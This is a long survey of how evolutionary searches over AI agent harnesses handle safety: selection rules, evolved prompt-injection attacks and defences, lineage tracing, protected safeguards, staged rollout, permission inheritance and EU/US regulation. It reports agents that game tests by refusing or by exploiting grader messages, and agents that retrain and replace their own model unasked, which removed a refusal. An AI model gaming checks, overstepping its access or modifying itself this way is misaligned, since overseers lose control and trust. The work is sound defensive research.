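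Rosser and Foerster did not use helpfulness in the search. They measured it afterwards, with questions that people often answer incorrectly, to catch refusals like these. They chose the "best" scaffolds by adding up the scores, after excluding those that had gamed the safety test. Even with helpfulness in the sum, the refusing scaffold would have scored higher than the one they selected, with a total of 176.0 across the three scores against 172.8. Excluding the refusing scaffold reduced the run's safety gain from 54 points to 8.

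The selected MMLU scaffold was also less helpful than every seed, so some of its safety score may come from unnecessary refusals too.

### Ignoring safety and rewarding harm

In the capability-only runs, which used crossover but did not select for safety, safety changed a lot but in no consistent direction. Compared with the most capable seed on each test, safety rose from 31.2 to 39.4 on DROP and from 17.8 to 58.0 on MMLU, and fell from 55.6 to 43.8 on GPQA. Rosser and Foerster conclude that ignoring safety had little effect, but the changes on MMLU and GPQA are too large to be sampling noise.

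That is what one would expect if safety had no stable link to the capability score. But three runs are too few to rule out a general tendency, and none of them left out crossover, so they can't show what it contributed.

The mode that rewarded unsafe answers ran once, on DROP, for ten generations. Claude was not told to look for unsafe designs, so they could spread only through selection. The most unsafe evolved scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 76.8 percent for the worst seed. Rosser and Foerster argue that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find, because this one was more unsafe than every seed after half as many generations as the safety-seeking runs had.

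The results don't support that claim. The two confidence intervals overlap, and a difference of 4.8 points between samples of 250 has a p-value of about 0.17. The safety-seeking run on the same capability test gained 45 points, but the two runs can't be compared fairly because the seeds were so unsafe that they had much more room to improve than to get worse, and the safety-seeking mode had extra mutation instructions. A fair test would start from scaffolds near 50 percent and use the same budget and equally helpful mutations in both directions.

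The most capable scaffold from this run gave unsafe answers 26.0 percent of the time, less often than any seed in the same evaluation, even though the search rewarded unsafe answers. This is only one scaffold, but it gives little reason to think that capable designs naturally become harmful.

The measurements are also in doubt. The seed that assigns expert roles scored 18.0 for safety in one evaluation, which implies that 82.0 percent of its answers were unsafe, but the other evaluation found only 46.4 percent unsafe. For each of the other six seeds, the two scores add up to roughly 100, as they should. If 82.0 is right, this seed was already as unsafe as the worst evolved scaffold. If 46.4 is right, it was the safest of the seven, with a score of 53.6, and the gains in the safety-seeking runs shrink to 32 and 31 points, with a loss of 4 points on GPQA.

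### Postponing the choice

Adding capability and safety into a single score fixes how much capability to give up for safety before anyone knows what the search can find. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision until the end. Its three objectives are completing the task, using tools properly, and limiting the influence of untrusted text, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output.

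For each request, MOAE evolves a separate short text policy for planning, using tools, checking results and stopping. The agent first attempts the task with a default policy. In each of two generations, a language model writes three new policies, each aimed at one objective, and the agent attempts the task with each. This makes seven attempts in total. Each new policy has one parent, and MOAE keeps every attempt on the Pareto front as a possible parent.

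MOAE uses a stricter rule for the final choice. It discards any attempt that did worse than the first on the task or on risk, then picks the remaining attempt with the best tool use, breaking ties in favor of the safer one. If every later attempt is discarded, it returns the first.

The table gives averages over 180 travel-planning requests with Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model.

| Choice | Task score | Risk |
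|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.748 | 0.304 |
| Best of seven independent attempts | 0.816 | 0.280 |
| MOAE's final choice | 0.844 | 0.208 |
| MOAE's safest attempt | 0.650 | 0.063 |

The safest attempts completed much less of the task. Jiang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not with Qwen3-30B, whose safest attempts did about as well on the task as its first ones.

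Part of the improvement over the first attempt is automatic, because MOAE can't return an answer that scored worse than that attempt on the task or on risk. The best-of-seven method follows the same rule when choosing its final answer, so it is the better comparison. On 200 requests from a separate test set, the average risk was 0.281 for the first attempt, 0.194 for best-of-seven and 0.181 for MOAE. Nearly nine tenths of the reduction therefore came from making seven attempts and filtering them rather than from evolution. The gains remained when a second evaluator, whose feedback the search had not used, scored the same attempts.

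On another benchmark, successful attacks on Qwen3 fell from 6 in 64 cases to none. Attacks that work nearly 5 percent of the time could still all fail in 64 cases, and Jiang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't establish general robustness. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't suit actions that can't be undone. For example, an agent shouldn't send seven emails to find out which is safest, though it could draft seven itineraries for comparison.

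### Working on the weaker score

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues avoided the problem of a lenient language-model judge by running the code their agents wrote. The two objectives of their system, Harmony Harness, are that the code passes functional tests and that it blocks a known exploit. An agent that refuses to write the code fails the functional tests. "Safety" here means the security of the code, which is little evidence of whether the agent itself would deceive someone or exceed its permissions.

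The search can rewrite almost the whole harness, including its tools, prompts and control logic. It keeps several harnesses, each the best so far for a different balance of the two objectives. Each child has one parent, and can replace up to two of these harnesses if it has a lower value of

$$g(H) = \max_j \lambda_j\,(z_j - f_j(H)),$$

where $f_j(H)$ is harness $H$'s score on objective $j$, $z_j$ is the best score any harness has reached on it, and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

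Suppose the best scores so far are 80 for functionality and 90 for security, and the weights are equal. Harness A scores 80 and 60, and harness B scores 68 and 70. A weighted sum would keep A, because its average is 70 and B's is 69. This rule compares each harness's largest shortfall from the best scores, so extra functionality can't make up for poor security. It keeps B, whose largest shortfall is 20 points, over A, whose largest is 30.

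Yu and colleagues use only the search tasks to choose a harness for deployment, picking the one for which the lower of its two scores is highest. They then test it on held-out tasks with familiar kinds of bug and on others with unfamiliar kinds. The table shows how often the code was both functional and secure. For comparison, they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's code with the two objectives merged into one score.

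| Tasks (30 in each set) | Starting harness | Darwin Gödel Machine, merged score | Harmony Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 46.7% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Held-out, familiar bugs | 50.0% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Held-out, unfamiliar bugs | 36.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Each task is worth 3.3 points, but the scores are averages of three runs and the gains are large. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain disappeared on unfamiliar bugs because some of its agents contained built-in assumptions about the search tasks. One agent treated every bug as a read past the end of a block of memory in the same text-decoding routine.

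When the search scored functionality alone, security rose slightly on the search tasks but fell on unfamiliar ones, by 3.4 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another. These drops amount to only one or two tasks, but an evaluation on the search tasks alone would have missed them.

The largest held-out test applied a harness evolved on the second benchmark to 357 programming tasks of a different type. The harness scored 89.4 percent on security, compared with 73.9 percent for a model writing code in one attempt, but scored 2 points lower than the model on functionality.

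Running the code didn't prevent reward hacking. The search couldn't edit the grader, but in one variant the model that edits the harness could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any child that was at least as functional as its parent. The winner scored 100 percent on both objectives on the search tasks, but Yu and colleagues inspected its code and found it insecure.

### Attacks that evolve too

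A defence that evolves against a fixed set of attacks may stop only those attacks. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) evolves both the attacks and the defences. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

The search evolves a complete harness to minimise the number of successful attacks. A harness can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80 percent of the starting harness's successes on every measure of usefulness. The starting harness completed 27 of 60 ordinary tasks, so a parent must complete at least 22. Rejected harnesses stay in the archive so the language model writing the next child can learn from their failures.

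The program chooses one parent for each child, allowing for luck in the scores. For each harness and measure, it draws a random value from the distribution $\text{Beta}(s+1,\, n-s+1)$, where $s$ is the number of successes in $n$ cases. This distribution narrows as $n$ grows. The program then picks a parent from the Pareto front of the drawn values.

Once some harnesses resist the original attacks, a second search evolves new attacks and keeps only those where the agent follows the planted instruction and still completes the user's task. The first search then resumes with these attacks added.

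On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, programming and everyday tasks, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 282 of 560 cases with the starting harness and 17 with the evolved one. Tasks completed under attack rose from 202 to 219. Two existing defences, AgentWatcher and CaMeL, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 53 tasks with one and none with the other. This is another form of the refusal problem, and both defences would have failed the 80 percent rule.

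The evolved attacks seem to have helped when Wang and colleagues continued the search from the same point with and without them. Among harnesses at least as useful as the chosen one, the lowest number of successful attacks was 17 with the evolved attacks and 146 without. In a separate comparison that started from the original harness, keeping an archive also helped. After 128 children, the lowest attack rate was 9.3 percent with Pareto selection, 19.1 percent with random choice among qualified parents, and 28.0 percent with a single lineage.

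The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues chose the harness on the same cases they used to report its results. They checked for copied attack text, which would catch only the crudest overfitting. Their transfer test used a new model, Qwen3.5-35B, but kept the same tasks and attacks. On this model, successful benchmark attacks fell from 180 to 5 of 560 (0.9 percent), but 15 of 82 evolved attacks (18 percent) still worked. An attacker who adapts to the defence could therefore succeed much more often than the headline result suggests.

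### A score or a requirement

All four systems treat safety as something to improve, and none makes every variant meet a minimum level of it.

| System | How safety affects selection | How usefulness affects selection |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBreeder | Objective on each cluster's Pareto front | Objective on the same front |
| MOAE | Objective during the search, then no worse than the first attempt | The same |
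| Harmony Harness | Objective, with the largest shortfall counting | The same |
| Evolution Under Fire | Objective | At least 80% of the starting successes, and an objective above that |

If $U$ is usefulness and $S$ is safety, a search that adds the two maximises $U + \lambda S$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to safety. A search with a hard constraint maximises $U$ among variants with $S \geq s_{\min}$.

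The argument for a constraint is that some harms should be ruled out however much capability comes with them. If safety and capability scores are summed, enough extra capability can offset any amount of harm, and the search will favor whichever trade-off raises the total most. A Pareto front avoids summing the scores, but it keeps the most capable variant as a parent however unsafe it is. Consistent with this view, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* separates the safety evidence required before an agent accepts a change from the change's usefulness score.

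It is also hard to predict how a given safety weight will affect risk and task performance. When Jiang and colleagues raised safety's weight in a weighted sum from a third to a half, risk fell from 0.207 to 0.142 and the task score fell from 0.792 to 0.742, figures that nobody could have worked out from the weights. A constraint at least sets the acceptable level directly.

A score works even when no variant is good enough yet. A minimum safety score of 80 would have rejected all seven of AgentBreeder's seeds and left the search without parents, although it later found scaffolds above that level. A score also keeps rewarding improvement in variants that already meet a minimum, which a constraint does not. For example, Evolution Under Fire's usefulness rule allowed helpfulness to fall from 54.8 to 48.3 percent on a second benchmark, while unsafe responses fell from 82.6 to 62.0 percent.

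Yu and colleagues made the only direct comparison, on their 30 search tasks.

| Selection rule | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Hard safety constraint | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Largest shortfall | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Yu and colleagues argue that the constraint did badly because evolution stopped improving security once it was acceptable. This is sensible, but the paper doesn't report the minimum security level, and a higher one might have given a very different result. The largest-shortfall rule beat the weighted sum by only two tasks on the combined measure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule alone doesn't explain their advantage, and the rule reached only 63.3 percent without the system's other new features.

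Their tasks also involved little conflict between the objectives. In a simplified version of the search, one harness ended up best on both. The choice of rule matters most when greater safety reduces performance, as it did for MOAE's safest attempts. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes such a tradeoff in a method that retrains the model itself, where a safety reward slowed both the loss of safety and the gain in capability.

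A developer can use both rules by rejecting variants below a minimum and scoring the rest on safety. The minimum suits behaviour that is never acceptable and is easy to detect, such as carrying out a planted instruction to send someone's data to a stranger. If no seed passes, the developer can start with a lower minimum and raise it as the population improves, as long as nobody deploys a variant that falls below the final minimum.

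Neither rule prevents needless refusal, because an agent that refuses everything passes any minimum score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The usefulness test has to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, covering the same subjects and calling for answers of the same length. AgentBreeder's multiple-choice questions didn't include such requests.

A minimum safety score can also let unsafe variants through by luck. A variant that is safe 92 percent of the time has about an 18 percent chance of scoring at least 95 on 100 test requests. If a search tries 200 such variants, about 36 will pass. Requiring a variant to pass on three fresh sets of 100 requests would reduce that chance to about 0.6 percent, while a variant that is safe 97 percent of the time would still pass all three about 78 percent of the time.

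## 2026: oversight when no person reviews each design

Ding and colleagues could read a shortlist of MAPE's programs and exclude the impractical ones, but nobody can do that for every variant in a large search. Developers have to rely on automatic tests, records and limits set in advance, all of which can fail.

### Three illustrations with invented numbers

Suppose a search makes 40 variants of an agent, all with a true accuracy of 60 percent, and tests each one on 50 tasks. The variants solve 30 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 3.5$. The best of 40 scores is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so the winner solves 37 or 38 tasks, or about 75 percent. The developer sees a 15-point gain, although all the variants are equally accurate. On 50 new tasks, the winner would score 60 percent on average.

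Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 40 variants had a true accuracy of 70 percent, it would score highest only about a quarter of the time.

Suppose that 25 variants each misbehave in 1 percent of cases, and that each must pass 100 tests without misbehaving before release. Each has a $0.99^{100} \approx 37$ percent chance of passing, so about nine of the 25 get through. If the search also made 25 variants that never misbehave, about 34 would pass, and more than a quarter of those would be faulty. With 300 tests, only about one of the faulty variants would pass. Catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases as reliably would take about 30,000 tests, and no number of tests will reveal a fault that appears only in situations the tests never produce.

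The third illustration involves crossover. Parent A has wide tool access and always asks a person before acting. Parent B has read-only access and never asks. Both are reasonably safe. If each child inherits each gene from a randomly chosen parent, the four possible children are equally likely. In the table, an agent starts with 60 points, gains 20 for wide access, and loses 5 for the delay if it asks.

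| Child | Tool access | Asks first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | Wide | Always | 75 |
| Copy of B | Read only | Never | 60 |
| New, cautious | Read only | Always | 55 |
| New, risky | Wide | Never | 80 |

The risky child has the highest score, so it wins every tournament it enters. In a large population with equal numbers of each kind, a tournament of three includes at least one risky child with probability $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58$ percent, so the risky kind's share of the parents rises from 25 to 58 percent in one generation.

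A program could reject this combination only if someone had thought to forbid it, and twenty on-off genes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists as a warning sign edits that pass alone but fail together. Gong and colleagues consider it an open problem which safety properties survive when separately tested updates are combined.

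### Reading the family tree

A person can read an evolved configuration because it is mostly text and numbers, and the lineage record shows where its parts came from. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping versions of everything that can change, including guardrails, retrieval rules and individual memories. A reviewer can then start with the winning configuration and read only the changes that led to it.

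Crossover makes tracing a winner's ancestry much more work. After 20 generations without crossover, a winner has 20 ancestors. With two parents per child and a population of 20, it can have as many as 350, with 30 (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) in the four most recent generations and 20 in each of the 16 before those. The reviewer can reduce this work by tracing one gene at a time, since a gene copied whole has a single line of descent, but that doesn't work for prompts that a language model has merged.

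Lineage records are also useful after a failure. Suppose a coding agent saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill, and later variants build workflows on it. Deleting the skill leaves those workflows in place. Gong and colleagues would use the record to find the descendants that may be affected, then quarantine or retest them. They also want the record to distinguish descendants that passed a test from untested ones, because a missing test result can otherwise be mistaken for a pass.

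If the search also keeps its rejected variants, researchers can measure whether selection itself favours risk. Gong and colleagues compare the average risk of the proposals with the average risk of those the search accepts:

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the measured risk of candidate $k$, $q_k$ is its share of the proposals, and $p_k$ is its share after selection. In their example, two equally common proposals cause harm in 10 and 30 percent of cases, an average of 20. If the search always takes the second, the shift is 10 percentage points. The calculation requires a safety test of every candidate, including the losers, so it costs more than checking the winner. But it can reveal a dangerous scoring rule before many generations have passed.

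A reviewer may still misread a record that is complete and clearly written. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), several models repeatedly rewrote the code that ran them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two OpenAI models, added a rule that deleted old parts of a conversation when it grew too long. The agent then lost information it needed, and its runs became longer. The model concluded that it was repeating useless attempts, so over three rounds it reduced the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its average score ended 9 points below the original 49-line program's. Each cut came with a plausible explanation, so a reviewer who read only the changes and explanations might well have approved them.

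*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) avoids much of the reviewing problem by replacing the population with a single line of versions. The system proposes one release candidate at a time and checks especially for tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. A person can easily follow the history of versions, but a single line can get stuck, as Axelrod's populations did when they settled on something like tit for tat.

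### Safeguards that the search cannot edit

Xu's method lets the model change anything in its harness. In each of the first five rounds, the model attempts 60 tasks, reads the complete records and rewrites the code. The method uses a single lineage, without crossover or competing variants.

All of Xu's safeguards are outside the editable code. A fixed program calls the model, runs its commands and records what happens. A separate check rejects edits to anything except the harness. The model works in a sandbox with little network access, and during evaluations the correct answers and grading tests enter the sandbox only after the agent has finished. A script then looks for signs of cheating, and other agents examine what it flags. They confirmed no cases of cheating in the evaluations that Xu reports, although a scan like this can miss kinds of cheating it wasn't designed to detect. Xu recommends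 keeping safeguards outside the harness in real deployments too, and reviewing the evolved code before use.

These measures protect the safeguards, but they don't establish that an edit is good. Xu's system accepted any new version that ran and passed basic checks. In the last round of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 benchmark tasks impossible to complete, and the benchmark score fell from 47 to 38. The system replayed old tasks to prevent such losses, but the 20 it replayed in that round included none from the affected category.

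Shah and Kathrotia say a harness should never control its own permissions, the program that grades it, or the logs of what it did. They also want these limits to be in code, because the model may not follow a written rule. In their experiment, one version of a bug-fixing agent had a rule in its instructions not to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, it finished without the required check six times, compared with three times for the original agent. The increase could be chance, but the rule clearly didn't work.

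A version with the check written in code had no such failures. When this version was moved to a stronger model, one unchecked change got through because the code let the agent finish on its last permitted turn whether or not it had run the tests. The search had written this check and could have rewritten it in a later round, so a check that matters for safety would have to go in the protected part.

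Protecting a benchmark from the search doesn't help if someone has already tampered with it, a risk that Roesner and Kohno demonstrated in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026).

### An agent that replaced its own model

A search over configurations is supposed to leave the language model unchanged. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the AI security company Irregular, described test agents that changed the model without being instructed to. Irregular used one open-weights model, whose files anyone can download, run and retrain, in two roles. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language invented for the test. The application initially scored 0 percent on held-out requests.

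The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. They didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, retrained it on examples and deployed the new version. Because the coding agent ran on the same model, future copies of the agent would also use the retrained version.

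The agent could do this because it had the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result, and retraining is a sensible way to teach a model an unfamiliar language. Irregular found that agents proposed retraining more often when they had the weights and tools, and less often when the application had an obvious fix in its code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, though they completed the whole update less reliably. These results are evidence that an agent with broad access may choose a much larger repair than its owner expected, but they don't show that the agent wanted to change itself.

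Irregular also showed that a model retrained in such an update could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every service that used the model.

The finding matters for evolutionary search, even though no population or selection was involved, because a lineage record lists changes to the genes. If an agent replaces the model underneath, every gene can stay the same while the behaviour changes, and earlier safety tests no longer apply. The simplest prevention is to give the agent read-only access to the weights. A developer can also record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does, and stop the agent if the hash no longer matches.

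### Tests the search has not seen

Retesting the winner on new tasks directly corrects for selection on noise. In the example with 40 equal variants, the winner would score about 60 percent, give or take 3.5 points, on a second set of 200 tasks, and its apparent gain would disappear.

They also catch designs that have overfit the benchmark. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that limits how many edits a candidate can combine and rejects proposals that look specific to one benchmark. It gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks it searched with and up to 4.7 on five benchmarks it had never used. These are the best results in each group, so they don't measure the average loss, but they suggest that much of a gain can fail to carry over to new benchmarks even when a search is designed to prevent overfitting.

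With GPT-5.6 Sol, Xu's evolved harness scored an average of 12.5 points higher than the original on five unfamiliar benchmarks, but most of the gain came from one benchmark. On that benchmark, the original often crashed because it fed the model search results that were too long, and shortening them raised the score from 34 to 90. On the other four, the average gain was only 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

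A gate that relies on a small test set can reject good changes as well as bad ones. One of Shah and Kathrotia's searches proposed raising the number of turns an agent could take from 12 to 18. Accuracy rose on the 12 development tasks but fell on the eight validation tasks, where a single task changes accuracy by 12.5 points. The change also broke a limit on token use, and the gate rejected it. Another search, which had no gate, raised the number of turns to 28. Its agent solved 17 of 40 held-out tasks, compared with 16 for the gated agent, but the gated agent used about a tenth as many tokens.

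A held-out set no longer gives an unbiased score once developers use it to choose among variants. If they test all 40 equally good variants on a second set of 50 tasks and keep the best, its score will again be about 75 percent. Developers can avoid this by running the final test on only one variant, or by using a new set each time.

Performance can also decline over many updates if each version is compared only with the one before it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a gate for robot skills that tests the old and new versions on 30 fresh episodes each. The new version replaces the old one only if its average reward is no more than 10 percent lower. If each update makes the robot 7 percent worse, then, ignoring noise in the tests, every update passes, and after ten of them performance is $0.93^{10} \approx 48$ percent of the original. Also comparing each new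 version with the first would stop the decline at the second update.

### Staged release and rollback

Some faults appear only in real use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore divides release into four stages:

1. The developer freezes the candidate so that it can't change during testing.
2. The candidate passes the statistical tests and other required checks.
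3. It runs as a "canary", with limited traffic, permissions or workload.
4. If it meets criteria set in advance, it becomes the permanent configuration.

If the canary trial fails, the previous configuration is restored. The paper requires a definite condition for stopping the trial and someone with the authority to stop it. If the agent adapts during the trial, the new version normally has to start again as a new candidate, because the earlier tests were of a different agent.

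*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar process in commercial use. New prompts and retrieval settings must pass regression tests, which check that old tasks still work, before a staged rollout. If a guardrail fails, the system can return to the previous version. LinkedIn first tried new workflows on new support tasks with little traffic. It also adds knowledge to long-term memory only as versioned items, so an operator can undo a bad addition to memory as well as a bad prompt.

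A canary's value depends on how common the fault is and whether anyone would notice it. In 500 conversations, a variant that misbehaves 1 percent of the time will almost certainly do so at least once, but one that misbehaves once in 10,000 cases has only a 5 percent chance of doing so. Monitoring for crashes or complaints may also miss an assistant that reveals private information politely. Even a trial that catches the first variant's fault would expose about five users to it. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* recommends reducing that risk by first replaying past failures and successes, then running the new version in the background without letting it act.

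Rollback restores an agent's configuration but does not undo what the agent has done. An operator can go back to yesterday's version of an office assistant, but cannot unsend the emails the assistant sent this morning. For agents that can take such actions, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* calls for transaction controls, which can hold an action back until it is safe to complete, and for procedures to compensate for damage. For an agent that only reads and summarises, it says a limited trial may be enough.

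The robot study compared a gate with automatic rollback, which accepted every update and restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three iterations. The researchers deliberately introduced faults that lowered performance by 16 to 36 percent. They point out that the gate, with its 10 percent limit, was almost bound to reject these, so its perfect record is little evidence of how it handles smaller faults. The gate stops a bad version before anyone relies on it, whereas rollback can respond only after performance has dropped. Rollback would also miss steady losses of 7 percent per iteration, because the latest version would be only 13.5 percent below the median.

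### Permissions that offspring cannot widen

Shah and Kathrotia propose that a modified harness should never be able to give itself broader access than its parent had. This is a good rule for one child, but it isn't enough for a population. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units of money and whose two children each inherit that limit. Neither child has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend 200.

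Zhu and Wang solve this by making children divide their parent's remaining authority. If the parent's budget is $B$ and it has spent $s$, the children's budgets $b_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i \leq B - s.$$

A parent that has spent 30 of its 100 units might give one child 40 and the other 30. The parent loses its authority in the same step that activates the children, so a crash can't leave both generations able to spend.

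The same accounting applies to rollback. If the first child spends 25 of its 40 units and the operator then restores its parent's configuration, the restored agent counts as a new generation with at most 15 units. Without this rule, an agent could recover a spent budget by returning to an old version of itself.

An operator can also revoke an ancestor's permission. The system records the revocation outside the agents and checks each agent's full ancestry before every protected action. Descendants therefore lose the permission too, even if they were offline when it was revoked and still have an old credential, and the operator doesn't have to find every copy.

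Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold under ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every action that matters for security passes through the checkpoint. If an agent can reach a bank account some other way, the ledger doesn't limit it. The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, in two separate implementations, and again in a test built around one modification by the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but not that a company could route all of its agents' actions through such a system. The rules also don't stop an agent from misusing authority it legitimately has, such as by spending its 40 units on the wrong supplier.

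The model allows only one parent per child, so it doesn't cover crossover. But Zhu and Wang's treatment of permissions suggests a way to handle the third illustration. They define a permission as a complete combination of details, such as the operation, the destination and the purpose, so that nobody can assemble a new permission from parts of old ones. In the illustration, parent A's permission would be "change files, with approval" and parent B's would be "read files, without approval". A child could inherit either one whole, but not "change files, without approval", which neither parent had. This would rule out the risky child without anyone listing the dangerous combinations, but it extends their idea beyond what their proofs cover.

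*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to hashes of its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change to these would cancel the credentials until a person or program authorised the agent again. This would have caught the replaced model in Irregular's test. But an ordinary agent's memory changes with every conversation, and in an evolving population all four change constantly. The search would stop if a person had to approve each change, but the credentials would add little protection if a program approved them all. A developer would have to decide which changes need a person's approval, such as a new tool or a new model, and which can go through automatically.

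### Legal rules for systems that keep changing

Product safety law usually requires an assessment before a product goes on sale, which works less well if the design keeps changing afterwards. The European Union and the United States both have rules that let a developer get some future changes assessed in advance.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. Article 3 defines this as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

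Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will remain compliant.

A provider doesn't need this exception if the search ends before the system goes on the market, because it can freeze the winner and assess it like any other design. The difficulty arises when the search continues afterwards. One of the Act's recitals describes continued learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, which seems to cover an evolving configuration. A provider could easily describe a change such as retrieving between 5 and 20 memories, because the allowed range is known. It's much less clear whether "any prompt that scores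 higher" describes a change or only a method for finding one. EvoMAS, which evolves a new team for every task, would produce thousands of designs that nobody could list beforehand. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how specific a plan has to be.

A customer that runs its own search can also take on new duties. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. If an agent retrained the model in such a system, as in Irregular's test, the change would probably be unplanned and could count as a substantial modification even though no person decided to make it.

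As adopted, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an agent that keeps evolving could lose its exemption.

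US law has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Congress added it in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

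The guidance allows automatic updates but recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. These limits suit a search over a few numerical settings better than one that rewrites prompts or invents tools. For example, a plan for a program that helps doctors find relevant records might allow the number of retrieved documents to vary between 5 and 20 and require each new setting to pass a test on 1,000 fresh cases.

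The reviewers then judge the limits and the tests instead of each design, so a weakness in the tests affects every later version. To avoid the slow decline the robot gate would allow, the plan would have to require comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised.
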